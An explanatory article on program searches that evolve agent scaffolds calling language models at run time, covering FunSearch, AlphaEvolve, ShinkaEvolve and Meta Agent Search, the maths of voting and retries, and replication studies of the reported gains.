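# Evolved agent scaffolds that call language models at run time

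## Programs found by search that contain a language model

An evolved agent scaffold is a program that calls a language model each time it runs. An automated search, rather than a programmer, creates it by generating many candidate programs, testing each on a set of tasks, and building new candidates from the better ones. This method developed from a slightly older technique in which a language model helps write a program but has no role in the finished program. The two use nearly identical search procedures.

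### Models, calls and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text in reply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as many simple processing units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes on its examples. A model whose weights stay fixed after training is called frozen. Searches for scaffolds usually leave the model frozen, so any improvement has to come from the text and code around it.

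A prompt is the text given to a language model, and a model call is one exchange in which the model receives a prompt and returns text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, explains that a model has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. For a second call to take account of the first, another program must copy the first answer into the second prompt. This program also runs tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a web search or a command line. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a request in an agreed format. The program recognises the request, carries it out and copies the result into the next prompt.

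That surrounding program is the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a general model coupled with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The control logic is the code that determines when to call the model, what to send it and when to stop. Many publications from 2026 say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Hugging Face prefers to distinguish the two, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, but acknowledges that usage has not settled. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the terms as synonyms. It also notes that a test of an agent measures the scaffold and the model working together, which applies to every score in this field.

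### How a program search works

Computer scientists used genetic programming to evolve programs long before language models existed. The mutation step was difficult because someone had to work out by hand which changes the search could make to the code for each kind of problem. Good general-purpose changes were hard to design. A language model trained on large amounts of human-written code can propose sensible edits without that preparation.

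FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, is the clearest example. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to online bin packing, among other problems. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives, using as few bins as it can. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which runs each candidate program and scores it. Most of the starting program is a fixed skeleton that places each item in the bin with the highest priority. The search can change only the short function that computes the priority. This function starts as "best fit", a standard rule that picks the fullest bin with room for the item.

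In each turn of the loop, the search picks two programs from its archive, which stores earlier candidates and their scores. It copies both into a prompt, the worse one first, labels them as versions 0 and 1 of the same function, and adds only the opening line of a version 2. The model writes the body. An evaluator runs the result on a set of packing problems and combines the outcomes into one score. If the new program exceeds its time or memory limit or produces invalid output, the search discards it. Otherwise, the program enters the archive with its score.

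The picking needs some care, because a search that always edits its current best program soon reaches one that no small change improves. FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every input, and chooses group *i* with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where *s* is a group's score and *T* is a "temperature". At a high temperature all groups have similar chances; at a low one the best group wins almost every time. The temperature falls as programs accumulate and then jumps back up, so periods of exploration alternate with periods of refinement. Within a group, shorter programs have better odds. FunSearch also divides the archive into "islands" that evolve separately. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a strong program from a surviving island.

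Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a fast, frozen code model and drew about a million samples from it, typically with 15 processes calling the model and 150 evaluating the results. On test problems with 100,000 items, the evolved bin-packing rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 3.79% for the best-fit heuristic. The rule is also easy to understand. It puts an item into a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise leaves more space, which avoids small gaps that would never be filled. Results in pure mathematics were harder to obtain. The search found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any known before, but only four of 140 runs found one of that size.

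AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, keeps its loop but extends nearly every part of it. In each cycle, AlphaEvolve samples a parent program and some others for inspiration, builds a prompt, asks the model for an edit, applies the edit, runs the evaluator and stores the result (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). It can edit whole files of hundreds of lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of at most about 20 lines. The prompt can include the scores and output of earlier attempts, along with background material from the user. Evaluation can take hours, and can proceed through increasingly difficult stages to eliminate weak candidates early. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch. It still relies on an automatic score, so Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments out of scope.

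### What comes out of the search

The usual product of these searches is ordinary code. AlphaEvolve's best-known example is a seven-line function that helps to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. For each machine that could take a job, it works out the share *c* of the free processor capacity that the job would use and the share *m* of the free memory, and returns the score

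$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The sum of the two fractions is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up processor and memory in equal proportion, and avoids leaving a machine with idle processors and no memory. Novikov and colleagues scored candidates in a simulator fed with historical workloads and checked the winner on more recent workloads that the search had not used. They then installed it across Google's whole fleet, where it runs without calling a language model and recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. They preferred it to a neural network trained for the same job partly because engineers can read, debug and predict it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, adds that the rule had already been in production for over a year.

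One reason to keep language models out of evolved programs is the computation they require. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and note that a model call usually takes vastly more computation than a small change to a candidate solution, such as adding an edge to a graph. They therefore evolved programs that search for solutions. Each program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow model call then produces a program that makes millions of fast attempts without calling a model.

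### Where the model sits

A general language model can contribute at search time, while candidate programs are still competing, or at run time, when somebody uses the finished program. FunSearch and the search that produced Google's scheduling rule used one only at search time, so the finished rule ranks machines without calling a language model.

Hand-written scaffolds use a language model only at run time. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used five of them as baselines in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. One asks a model to reason through the same question several times and combines the answers, and another has models debate each other. People devised these procedures and wrote the code without any search.

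Evolved scaffolds use a language model both during the search and at run time. In an experiment on grid puzzles by Hu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote new candidate agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. GPT-4 worked within a small framework that included a ready-made function for querying a model, so a candidate could contain any number of model calls. The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents edit their own code, is another example.

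The same search engine can produce programs that call a language model and programs that don't. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, used theirs to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The winning program is self-contained. It lays the circles out in a spiral and improves the layout with standard numerical methods. They then applied the engine to competition mathematics and allowed each candidate up to ten model calls per problem. The winner was a scaffold that makes seven calls to a small OpenAI model: three to propose solutions, three to criticise them and one to write the final answer. Both searches used the same archive and the same machinery for proposing edits, but they differed in the task and in whether the evolving code could call a model.

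Apart from any safety concerns, that difference makes scaffolds harder to evaluate and to understand from their code. An evaluator for a packing rule costs little to run and gives the same score every time. Testing a scaffold requires paid model calls for every candidate, and the score varies because the model's replies vary; Hu and colleagues ran each agent five times over their puzzle sets to reduce the noise. An engineer also learns less from reading the finished program. The seven lines of the scheduling rule determine everything it will do, whereas a scaffold's behaviour depends on model weights that are not in its code, and changes if someone substitutes another model.

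The distinction matters because some writers on AI safety, including Eric Drexler, have proposed narrow tools as a safer substitute for general AI. A program search that pursues a single score looks like a good candidate for such a tool, and a seven-line scheduling rule looks like a very safe product. But if the search produces a program that calls a general model, that model runs wherever the program does, and the narrow score may be a poor guide to what the program can do. The search tool itself has been described as both specialized and general. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* calls it "a specialized AI coding agent", while Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of its uses from chip design to delivery routes, says it is becoming a "versatile, general-purpose system". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as an example of general-purpose AI, which it defines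 as AI that can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialised function.

### The tests used to score scaffolds

Research on evolved scaffolds mostly takes its tasks from public benchmarks, and five recur. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent repairs reported faults in popular Python projects. According to Anthropic, a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any that already worked. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. Terminal-Bench has longer technical jobs on the command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source code or training a machine-learning model. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students. Lange and colleagues evolved their seven-call scaffold on the 30 questions from 2024. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into small, unfamiliar games without instructions,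 so it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

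## What an evolved scaffold does when it runs

Some notation helps to keep the scaffold and the model apart. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, use *x* for the task, *h* for the scaffold (from "harness"), θ for the model's weights and *y* for a run, meaning the full sequence of what the agent saw and did. They write a single run as

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x; h)$$

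The symbol ∼ means "is a random draw from", and π with the subscript θ stands for the probabilities of all the runs that a model with weights θ could produce on task *x* inside scaffold *h*. The draw is random because a language model generates its words partly by chance, so the same task, scaffold and model can produce different runs. A search for scaffolds changes *h* and keeps θ fixed.

For a scaffold without tools, the formula expands into separate model calls. Before call number *k*, the code builds a prompt *u* from the task and the replies so far, and the model returns a reply *r* with some probability *p*. If there are *n* calls, the probability of the whole run is

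$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x; h) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p_\theta(r_k \mid u_k), \qquad u_k = h(x, r_1, \dots, r_{k-1})$$

The scaffold determines the prompts and their order, but every factor in the product depends on θ, so nobody can work out from *h* alone how likely any answer is.

Computer scientists have studied programs with this kind of dependence since 1939, when Alan Turing described the oracle machine. It is an ordinary program that can query an outside source, the oracle, and use the answer. For example, a two-line program can pass its input to the oracle and return the reply. With an oracle for prime numbers, this program tests whether a number is prime, and with an oracle for chess, it plays perfect chess. We can't say what the program can do until we specify the oracle.

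An evolved scaffold depends on its model much as Turing's oracle machine depends on its oracle. But the oracle answers only one kind of question and never errs, whereas a language model accepts any text, replies partly at random and makes mistakes. Much of the code in a scaffold therefore exists to catch wrong answers.

The scaffold is much smaller than the model it calls. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoAlloc*, evolved scaffolds for competition mathematics around Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion weights. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold for the same kind of problem fills two printed pages. Changing θ can also change how well a scaffold performs. Wang and colleagues ran the same scaffold with three models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. It solved 69.9% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, 75.3% with GPT-5.4 and 59.4% with GPT-5.4 mini.

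### Seven calls for one mathematics problem

Lange and colleagues print the full code of ShinkaEvolve's mathematics scaffold, which is short enough to follow from beginning to end. The scaffold receives the text of an AIME problem and a function that sends a prompt to a model. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The scaffold prompts the model to put its final answer inside a marked box so that the code can find it.

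The first three calls present the same problem but describe a different solver each time. The first is a cautious mathematician who breaks everything into the smallest possible steps. The second is an intuitive one who looks for symmetries or a change of perspective, and the third is a mathematician with a background in computer science who thinks in terms of states and recurrence relations. All three calls run at a temperature of 0.7. A language model writes by scoring every possible next word and drawing one, and temperature controls how random that draw is. At 0.7 the three solutions would probably differ even if the prompts were identical.

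The scaffold then makes three reviewer calls at a temperature of 0.1, one for each solution. The prompt describes a sceptical peer reviewer who rechecks the calculations. If a solution relies on a pattern, the reviewer must test the pattern on several new examples. The reviewer must also explain any error and supply a corrected answer.

In the seventh call, which runs at temperature 0, the model plays the role of editor-in-chief of a mathematics journal. The prompt contains the problem, all three solutions and all three reviews. The model has to list the answer each reviewed attempt reached, judge which approach is most reliable and write a definitive solution.

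The code then searches the editor's reply for a boxed number of up to three digits. If it finds none, because the reply is missing or badly formatted, it takes the most common answer among the reviews, or among the original solutions if the reviews contain no answer either. If everything else fails, it returns 000. Normally the editor's answer is final, even if it matches only one attempt and two others agree on a different answer. When a call fails, the scaffold inserts a fixed sentence in place of the missing solution or review and continues.

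Lange and colleagues ran the search for 75 generations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini proposed the code, and gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, answered each candidate's calls. Each candidate attempted the 30 problems from 2024 three times. With up to ten calls per attempt, scoring one candidate could take up to 900 calls, and the whole search up to 67,500. Another candidate used all ten calls and did about as well as the one that used seven.

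The evolved code could not raise the limit of ten model calls per problem. Two comment lines in the file mark off the part that the search may edit, and the limit is outside that part. The surrounding code gives each candidate a version of the model-calling function that enforces the limit.

### Results on other years and with other models

The search selected the scaffold using the 2024 problems. On those problems, the scaffold scored 34.4%, compared with 18.4% for the base agent and 24.4% for a majority vote among five calls, according to an online summary of the conference version of the paper by Lange and colleagues. When Lange and colleagues tested the scaffold on other years' problems, the improvement was smaller for 2023, possibly because gpt-4.1-nano had already seen those problems in training, and larger for 2025.

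They also replaced gpt-4.1-nano with gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-4.1 and o4-mini without evolving the scaffold again, and the scaffold improved the accuracy of each. According to the same summary, it raised o4-mini's accuracy from 65.6% to 94.4%. The scaffold's procedure evidently works with more than one model. But o4-mini without the scaffold was almost twice as accurate as gpt-4.1-nano with it.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that a hand-written majority vote beat this scaffold and others found by automated search on the 2025 problems. When they reran the evolved scaffolds ten times instead of three, accuracy on the 2024 problems was also lower than first reported. They explain that three runs over 30 questions give a noisy score, so a search that keeps the highest scorer will partly select for luck. The vote's win is consistent with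 the earlier 2025 result, because a scaffold can comfortably beat a single call and still lose to a majority vote over several calls.

Evolved scaffolds sometimes beat voting with gpt-4.1-nano. *MLExpert* (2026) used searches to select scaffolds for this model on the 2025 problems, then tested them unchanged on the 2023, 2024 and 2026 problems. One scaffold reached 38.1% accuracy with an average of 3.51 calls per problem, beating a fixed majority vote with fewer calls. Another reached 40.0% but needed about 8.6 calls.

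### What repeated calls can add

The simplest way to use extra calls is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. Suppose that each call is right with probability *p*, that the calls are independent, and that there is only one wrong answer to choose. A majority of three is then right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term covers three right answers and the second covers two. The majority is right with probability 0.648 if *p* is 0.6, but only 0.352 if *p* is 0.4, so voting makes things worse in the second case. With five calls, these probabilities become 0.683 and 0.317. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of a mathematics competition for AI systems, traces the argument for voting to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Under this theorem, the majority converges on the right answer as the number of votes grows, provided that *p* is above one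 half and errors are independent.

Voting helped gpt-4.1-nano on AIME, even though a single call was right less than a fifth of the time, because an AIME problem has 999 possible wrong answers. If the wrong votes scatter, the right answer can win with only two votes out of five. In the extreme case where no two wrong answers match, voting over five calls raises accuracy from 0.4 to about 0.71, compared with 0.317 if all the wrong answers matched.

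How much wrong answers vary depends on the model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in models without changing their weights, and collected 74,944 samples across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Agreement among several calls is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right when a model tends to repeat the same mistakes.

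Repeated calls help much more when something can check the answers. With a perfect checker, a scaffold can keep trying until an answer passes, and the chance that at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With a checker that can recognize a right answer, ten independent tries raise a success rate of 0.1 to about 0.65. Without the checker, the ten answers may well include a right one, but picking one at random still succeeds only a tenth of the time. If the success rate of a single try is zero, more tries don't help.

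Much of this gain disappears if the checker makes even occasional mistakes. Suppose a checker passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the scaffold returns the first answer that passes. With ten tries, the scaffold then returns a right answer about 46% of the time. Unlimited tries would raise that only to 53%, because nearly half of the answers that pass are wrong.

The reviewers in ShinkaEvolve's scaffold are imperfect checkers, since gpt-4.1-nano writes both the solutions and the reviews. Unlike a vote, however, a reviewer call can correct a worked solution, which the first call did not have. If a mistake is easier to spot than to avoid, this can produce a right answer that none of the original solutions contained. The formulas for voting and retrying omit this possibility, so they do not give an upper limit on what a scaffold with reviewers can achieve.

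### When errors come together

The arithmetic so far assumes that calls fail independently, and calls to one model usually don't. A misleading phrase in a problem may mislead every call in the same way. *Model Capability Dominates* measures the loss with an effective number of votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here *N* is the number of calls and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two calls, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the calls always fail together. At a correlation of 0.3, eight calls are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. As *N* grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at that correlation more calls can't provide the equivalent of more than 3.3 independent votes.

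*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calculates the variance of the share of calls that answer a question correctly. If *N* calls are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. If the calls have correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ and levels off at *p*(1 − *p*)ρ, because extra calls average out the random part of the error but not the shared part.

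One remedy is to make the calls differ, as ShinkaEvolve's scaffold does with its three mathematicians. *Model Capability Dominates* examines giving voters different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. The paper concludes that this does not solve the problem and that the model's accuracy matters much more. Because this evidence concerns voting, the three descriptions may still be useful when an editor compares the solutions, but it is risky to assume that they make one model equivalent to three independent experts.

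Using several different models is a more drastic remedy, but their errors overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap among more accurate models and among those from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much this can hurt a majority vote. A vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of its legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect checker could have reached that figure. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

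Giving more weight to confident answers doesn't seem to help either. Althoubi compared weighted votes with plain majority votes in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. After statistical correction, none of the weighted votes did better.

Retries have the same problem. Wang and colleagues gave an agent five independent attempts at each Terminal-Bench task and used the benchmark's tests to pick a successful one. The average success rate over three models rose from 67.6% to 82.0%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 67.6% chance, five attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. But tasks differ in difficulty, so an agent may solve some on almost every attempt and others on almost none, and retries mostly repeat earlier successes and failures. When the model had to choose among its five attempts without the tests, the average rose only from 68.2% to 72.3%. Most of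 the benefit therefore depended on reliable tests, which people had written for each task.

### A fixed pipeline and an agent loop

The agents in that Terminal-Bench experiment work in a loop, in which the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts its search from an agent of this type. ShinkaEvolve's mathematics scaffold, by contrast, is a fixed pipeline, whose code sets the number and order of model calls in advance.

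Suppose the task is to build the Linux kernel from source code. The model has a command line as its tool and might first list the files in a folder. Over the following calls, it might read the build instructions, start the build, get an error about a missing library, install the library and run the build again. The scaffold's code contains no plan for these steps, so it may be shorter than the mathematics scaffold's code.

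In the notation above, the prompt for each call now also depends on the outputs *o* of the earlier commands:

$$u_k = h(x, r_1, o_1, \dots, r_{k-1}, o_{k-1})$$

The outputs come from the computer the agent is working on, so a run depends on the state of that machine as well as on *h* and θ. A reader can also no longer find the number of calls *n* in the code.

The two designs differ most in what determines the next step. In the mathematics scaffold, the code does, so gpt-4.1-nano's replies cannot add an eighth call or skip the reviews. They affect only the text of later prompts and the final answer. An engineer can list every call by reading the code before the program runs. In an agent loop, the engineer can list the available tools, but the order in which the agent uses them, and for what, depends on the model.

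The scaffolds also differ in what they may return. For AIME, only a whole number from 0 to 999 counts towards the score, but the scaffold itself returns the editor's entire reply. Anyone who used it without a step that extracts the number would receive free text from a language model. An agent with a command line can leave behind a program, a trained model, a changed settings file or anything else that the machine can store. The tests on Terminal-Bench check whether the requested result is there, and may give little information about whatever else the agent produced.

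The mathematics scaffold can change very little outside itself. Its code joins pieces of text, calls a model and searches the replies for numbers. It has no command line or web access and writes no files, so its main outside effect, apart from its answer, is the charge for seven model calls. Other searches have produced candidates that try to do more. When Gideoni and colleagues ran Automated Design of Agentic Systems with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the designer, many of the resulting scaffolds failed because they tried to draw plots or run code that the inner model would write. An agent loop with a command line can, by design, run code, edit or delete files, install software and, if the machine is online, send data elsewhere. These changes can outlast the run, so a fair second attempt needs a fresh copy of the machine.

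The mathematics scaffold stops after the editor's reply and the search for a boxed number, whether or not the answer is right. In an agent loop, the run normally ends when the model outputs a statement that the task is finished or a reply without another command. The run can end too early or continue long after progress has stopped, so developers add an outer limit. Wang and colleagues limited each model to generating 128,000 tokens (words or fragments of words).

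Some scaffolds fall between these two designs. The *MLExpert* scaffold that averages 3.51 calls must make more calls on some problems than on others. A program can vary the number of calls without giving the model any tools, for example by making a third call only when the first two answers disagree. The replies then affect how long the program runs, but the code still defines every path it can take.

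## Search in which a fixed designer writes new agents

In 2024, Hu and colleagues proposed that a language model could write complete scaffolds while a search stored the results and built on them. They named the field Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) and their own algorithm Meta Agent Search. The algorithm's designer is fixed, meaning that the same model writes every candidate under the same instructions. The search can influence later proposals only through its archive of earlier agents, which it copies into the prompt.

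"Automated Design of Agentic Systems" divides any method of this kind into three parts. The search space is the set of scaffolds the method can express, the search algorithm determines which to try, and the evaluation function scores each one. Meta Agent Search has a simple search algorithm and an ordinary evaluation function, and differs from earlier work mainly in its search space.

### Why search over code

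Most earlier methods searched over prompts. PromptBreeder, for example, rewrites an agent's prompts but keeps its workflow, so it cannot turn a scaffold that makes one model call into one that makes three calls and compares the answers. Other methods searched over graphs, in which each node is a model with a prompt and each connection carries text from one node to the next. A graph search can add a reviewer or change which nodes receive each answer. But a plain graph cannot naturally express an instruction such as "repeat until the reviewer finds no fault, but at most five times", and these searches usually left the tools fixed as well.

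Python is Turing-complete, which means that with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A program can contain any prompt as text, and it can reproduce any graph of model calls by making the same calls in the same order. The space of programs therefore includes every prompt and graph, and adds loops, conditions and new tools. This is why Hu and colleagues write that a search over code could in theory discover any possible scaffold.

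In practice their searches tried only 25 or 30 programs each, so the result depended heavily on what the designer tended to write. A larger space can also be harder to search, but Hu and colleagues expect code to be easier than a special notation for graphs, because language models have trained on far more code. They also consider it a safety advantage that people can read and debug an agent written in code.

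### How Meta Agent Search works

Hu and colleagues gave the designer a framework of fewer than 100 lines of code. The designer writes only the body of a function called "forward", which receives the task and returns an answer. A candidate specifies a role, such as "Physics Expert", an instruction and the required outputs. The framework then builds the prompt, queries the model and returns those outputs.

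Self-Refine, one of the hand-made agents, takes little code. Its forward function asks the model for an answer and then enters a loop. In each round, a critic call reviews the answer, and another tries again with the criticism in its prompt. The loop ends when the critic marks the answer correct or after five rounds.

The archive starts with hand-made agents of this kind and their scores. In each iteration, the designer receives a description of the task, the framework's code, a list of common programming mistakes and the whole archive, along with an instruction to write an "interestingly new" agent. It returns its reasoning, a name for the agent and the code.

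The designer then reflects on its proposal in two rounds. In the first, it compares the proposal with the archive, replaces it if it isn't new enough, and looks for errors. In the second, it checks the code against the list of mistakes again. The evaluator then runs the agent on a validation set, a group of tasks set aside for scoring candidates. If the code crashes, the designer receives the error message and repairs the program, up to five times. Finally, the search adds the agent and its score to the archive.

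Meta Agent Search keeps every earlier agent, good or bad, and shows them all to the designer, so the prompt grows with each iteration and the designer itself has to choose which ones to build on. FunSearch instead showed its model two programs at a time and favoured high scorers.

### Grid puzzles

Hu and colleagues first tried the algorithm on ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. They used only easy puzzles with grids of at most five by five squares, 20 for validation and 60 for the final test. The agents had to write the rule as a program, which they could run on the example pairs. After 25 iterations, the best agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-made agent. The 95% confidence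 intervals overlap, extending nearly four points either side of the first figure and just over three points either side of the second.

The winning agent asks GPT-3.5 for five programs and drops any that solves none of the examples. For each remaining program, it makes one call for general feedback and three more for feedback from the viewpoint of experts in efficiency, readability and simplicity. It then refines each program three times. In a final call, it gives the model the three best programs and asks for the answer. One puzzle can take up to 41 model calls, whereas the hand-made agent that combines several answers samples only five answers, so the comparison does not control for the amount of computation.

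Hu and colleagues trace this design back through the archive. An agent that generated several solutions, refined them and combined the best appeared in iteration 3. Diverse feedback appeared in iteration 5, expert evaluation in iteration 11 and simulated human feedback in iteration 12. The winning design combines all of these, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that the archive supplies stepping stones for later designs.

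The winner's code also contains a step that looks like a mistake. To avoid repetition, it splits all the feedback into single words, discards duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the refinement calls receive a jumbled list of words instead of sentences. The agent still came first, but its score applies to the whole program and does not distinguish steps that helped from steps that merely did no serious harm.

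### Mathematics, reading and science

The other experiments used four question sets. MGSM contains school mathematics problems in several languages. DROP asks questions about a passage of text and scores answers by F1, a measure of how closely their words match the correct answer. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Hu and colleagues ran a separate 30-iteration search for each set. They used 128 questions for validation and 800 for the test, except on GPQA, where they used 32 and 166.

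| Test set | Best hand-made agent | Prompt optimization | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search from an empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM (%) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU (%) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA (%) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains are large on DROP and MGSM but only about three points on MMLU and GPQA, where the confidence intervals overlap. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of the harder questions, which no arrangement of calls can supply. On reading and mathematics, it often had the knowledge but made mistakes that a good scaffold could catch. Prompt optimization, which rewrites the instructions but not the workflow, did worse than Meta Agent Search on all four sets, which is consistent with the argument for searching over code.

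A search cost about $300 for each of these sets and about $500 for ARC. Most of the money paid for the GPT-3.5 calls that candidates made during evaluation, rather than the GPT-4 calls used to design them.

### Agents moved to other tasks and models

An agent found by searching on one set of problems may use methods that help only on those problems. Hu and colleagues tested this by running the three best mathematics agents, unchanged, on other tasks. On GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, the best of the three scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-made agent. On a harder version with larger numbers, the scores were 31.2% and 18.0%.

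The three mathematics agents also beat the hand-made agents on reading, but not on every subject. They scored between 70.4 and 71.9 on the reading benchmark DROP, where the best hand-made agent scored 65.8 and the agent that the search had found for DROP itself scored 79.4. On MMLU they scored between 62.4% and 67.0%, about the same as the hand-made agents, and on GPQA all three scored slightly below the best hand-made agent.

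Hu and colleagues also moved the three best ARC agents from GPT-3.5 to stronger models. With GPT-4, the best of them solved 37.0% of the puzzles, compared with 23.0% for the best hand-made agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 48.3% and 39.3%. But the agent that ranked first with GPT-3.5 solved 38.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly less than the hand-made Self-Refine. A different agent, with simpler feedback and more refinement, came first with the stronger models. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was poor at judging answers and needed an elaborate feedback system to compensate.

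### Whether the archive helps

When Hu and colleagues started the mathematics search with an empty archive, it found an agent that scored 67.5%, about 14 points higher than the agent from the search that started with seven good examples. They suggest that the examples had narrowed the designer's exploration. Luck may also have played a part, since two searches with identical settings can produce different agents. The confidence intervals cover the uncertainty in testing a finished agent but don't include this variation between searches.

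El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested the archive by changing only which earlier agents the designer saw. They kept the setup close to that of Meta Agent Search, with GPT-4o as the designer, GPT-3.5 inside the agents and 30 iterations. One version showed the designer every earlier agent, as Meta Agent Search does. Another showed it only the seven hand-made agents, so it never saw its own earlier designs. A third showed it the seven highest scorers so far. They ran each version three times and tested the agent with the best training score on questions that the search had not used.

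| What the designer saw | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search: best hand-made agent | 64.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 30.0 | 49.0 |
| All earlier agents | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| Only the hand-made agents | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 | 55.9 |
| The seven highest scorers | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 | 55.2 |

A designer that saw the full archive did worse than one that saw none of its own earlier work. Most of the difference comes from MGSM, and it is uncertain because each version had only three runs. Showing the designer only the best agents gave the highest scores on the training questions, and El and colleagues conclude from this that evolution helps. That advantage disappeared on the held-out questions. The designer's general knowledge of how to write agents, combined with picking the best of 30 independent attempts, was enough to explain all of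 the average improvement.

The experiment also partly replicates Meta Agent Search, but with smaller gains. With the full archive, the gain over the best hand-made agent was about 3 points on MGSM, compared with 14 in the original, and about 7 points on DROP, compared with nearly 14.

### Similar agents and the cost of designing them

A search produces dozens of agents but normally delivers one. If different agents were good at different questions, a user could keep several and send each question to the most suitable. El and colleagues measured how far the agents differed by listing each agent's scores on the training questions as a vector *s* and comparing two agents by cosine similarity:

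$$\text{similarity}(i,j) = \frac{s_i \cdot s_j}{\lVert s_i \rVert \, \lVert s_j \rVert}$$

If each answer is either right or wrong, the numerator is the number of questions that both agents got right. Two agents that each solve 64 questions, 48 of them in common, have a similarity of 0.75. The search that kept the highest scorers produced the most similar agents, and El and colleagues conclude that selection improves agents but reduces their variety.

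The paper acknowledges that its similarity measure is biased toward making accurate agents look alike. Two agents that are each right on 90% of the questions must both be right on at least 80% of them, so their similarity can't fall below 0.89, while weak agents can have a similarity of zero. Part of the apparent variety in the full-archive search may therefore come from its many poor agents, although a measure without this bias showed similar trends.

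For 94% to 96% of the questions, depending on the version, at least one of the 90 agents from that version's three runs answered correctly. This suggests a large potential gain from choosing the right agent for each question, but these figures overstate that gain because MMLU and GPQA questions have four options. Ninety agents guessing at random would almost certainly include a correct guess on every question.

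El and colleagues also asked when automated design pays for itself. A designed agent has a fixed design cost *C*₀ and a running cost per question. Suppose that it has accuracy *a*_d and running cost *c*_d, and that the hand-made agent has accuracy *a*_h and running cost *c*_h. The two cost the same per correct answer after

$$n = \frac{C_0}{c_h \dfrac{a_d}{a_h} - c_d}$$

questions. If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, the designed agent never catches up. An agent that is 10% more accurate, for example, must cost less than 10% more to run. The designed agents were usually more expensive than the hand-made ones because they made more or longer calls.

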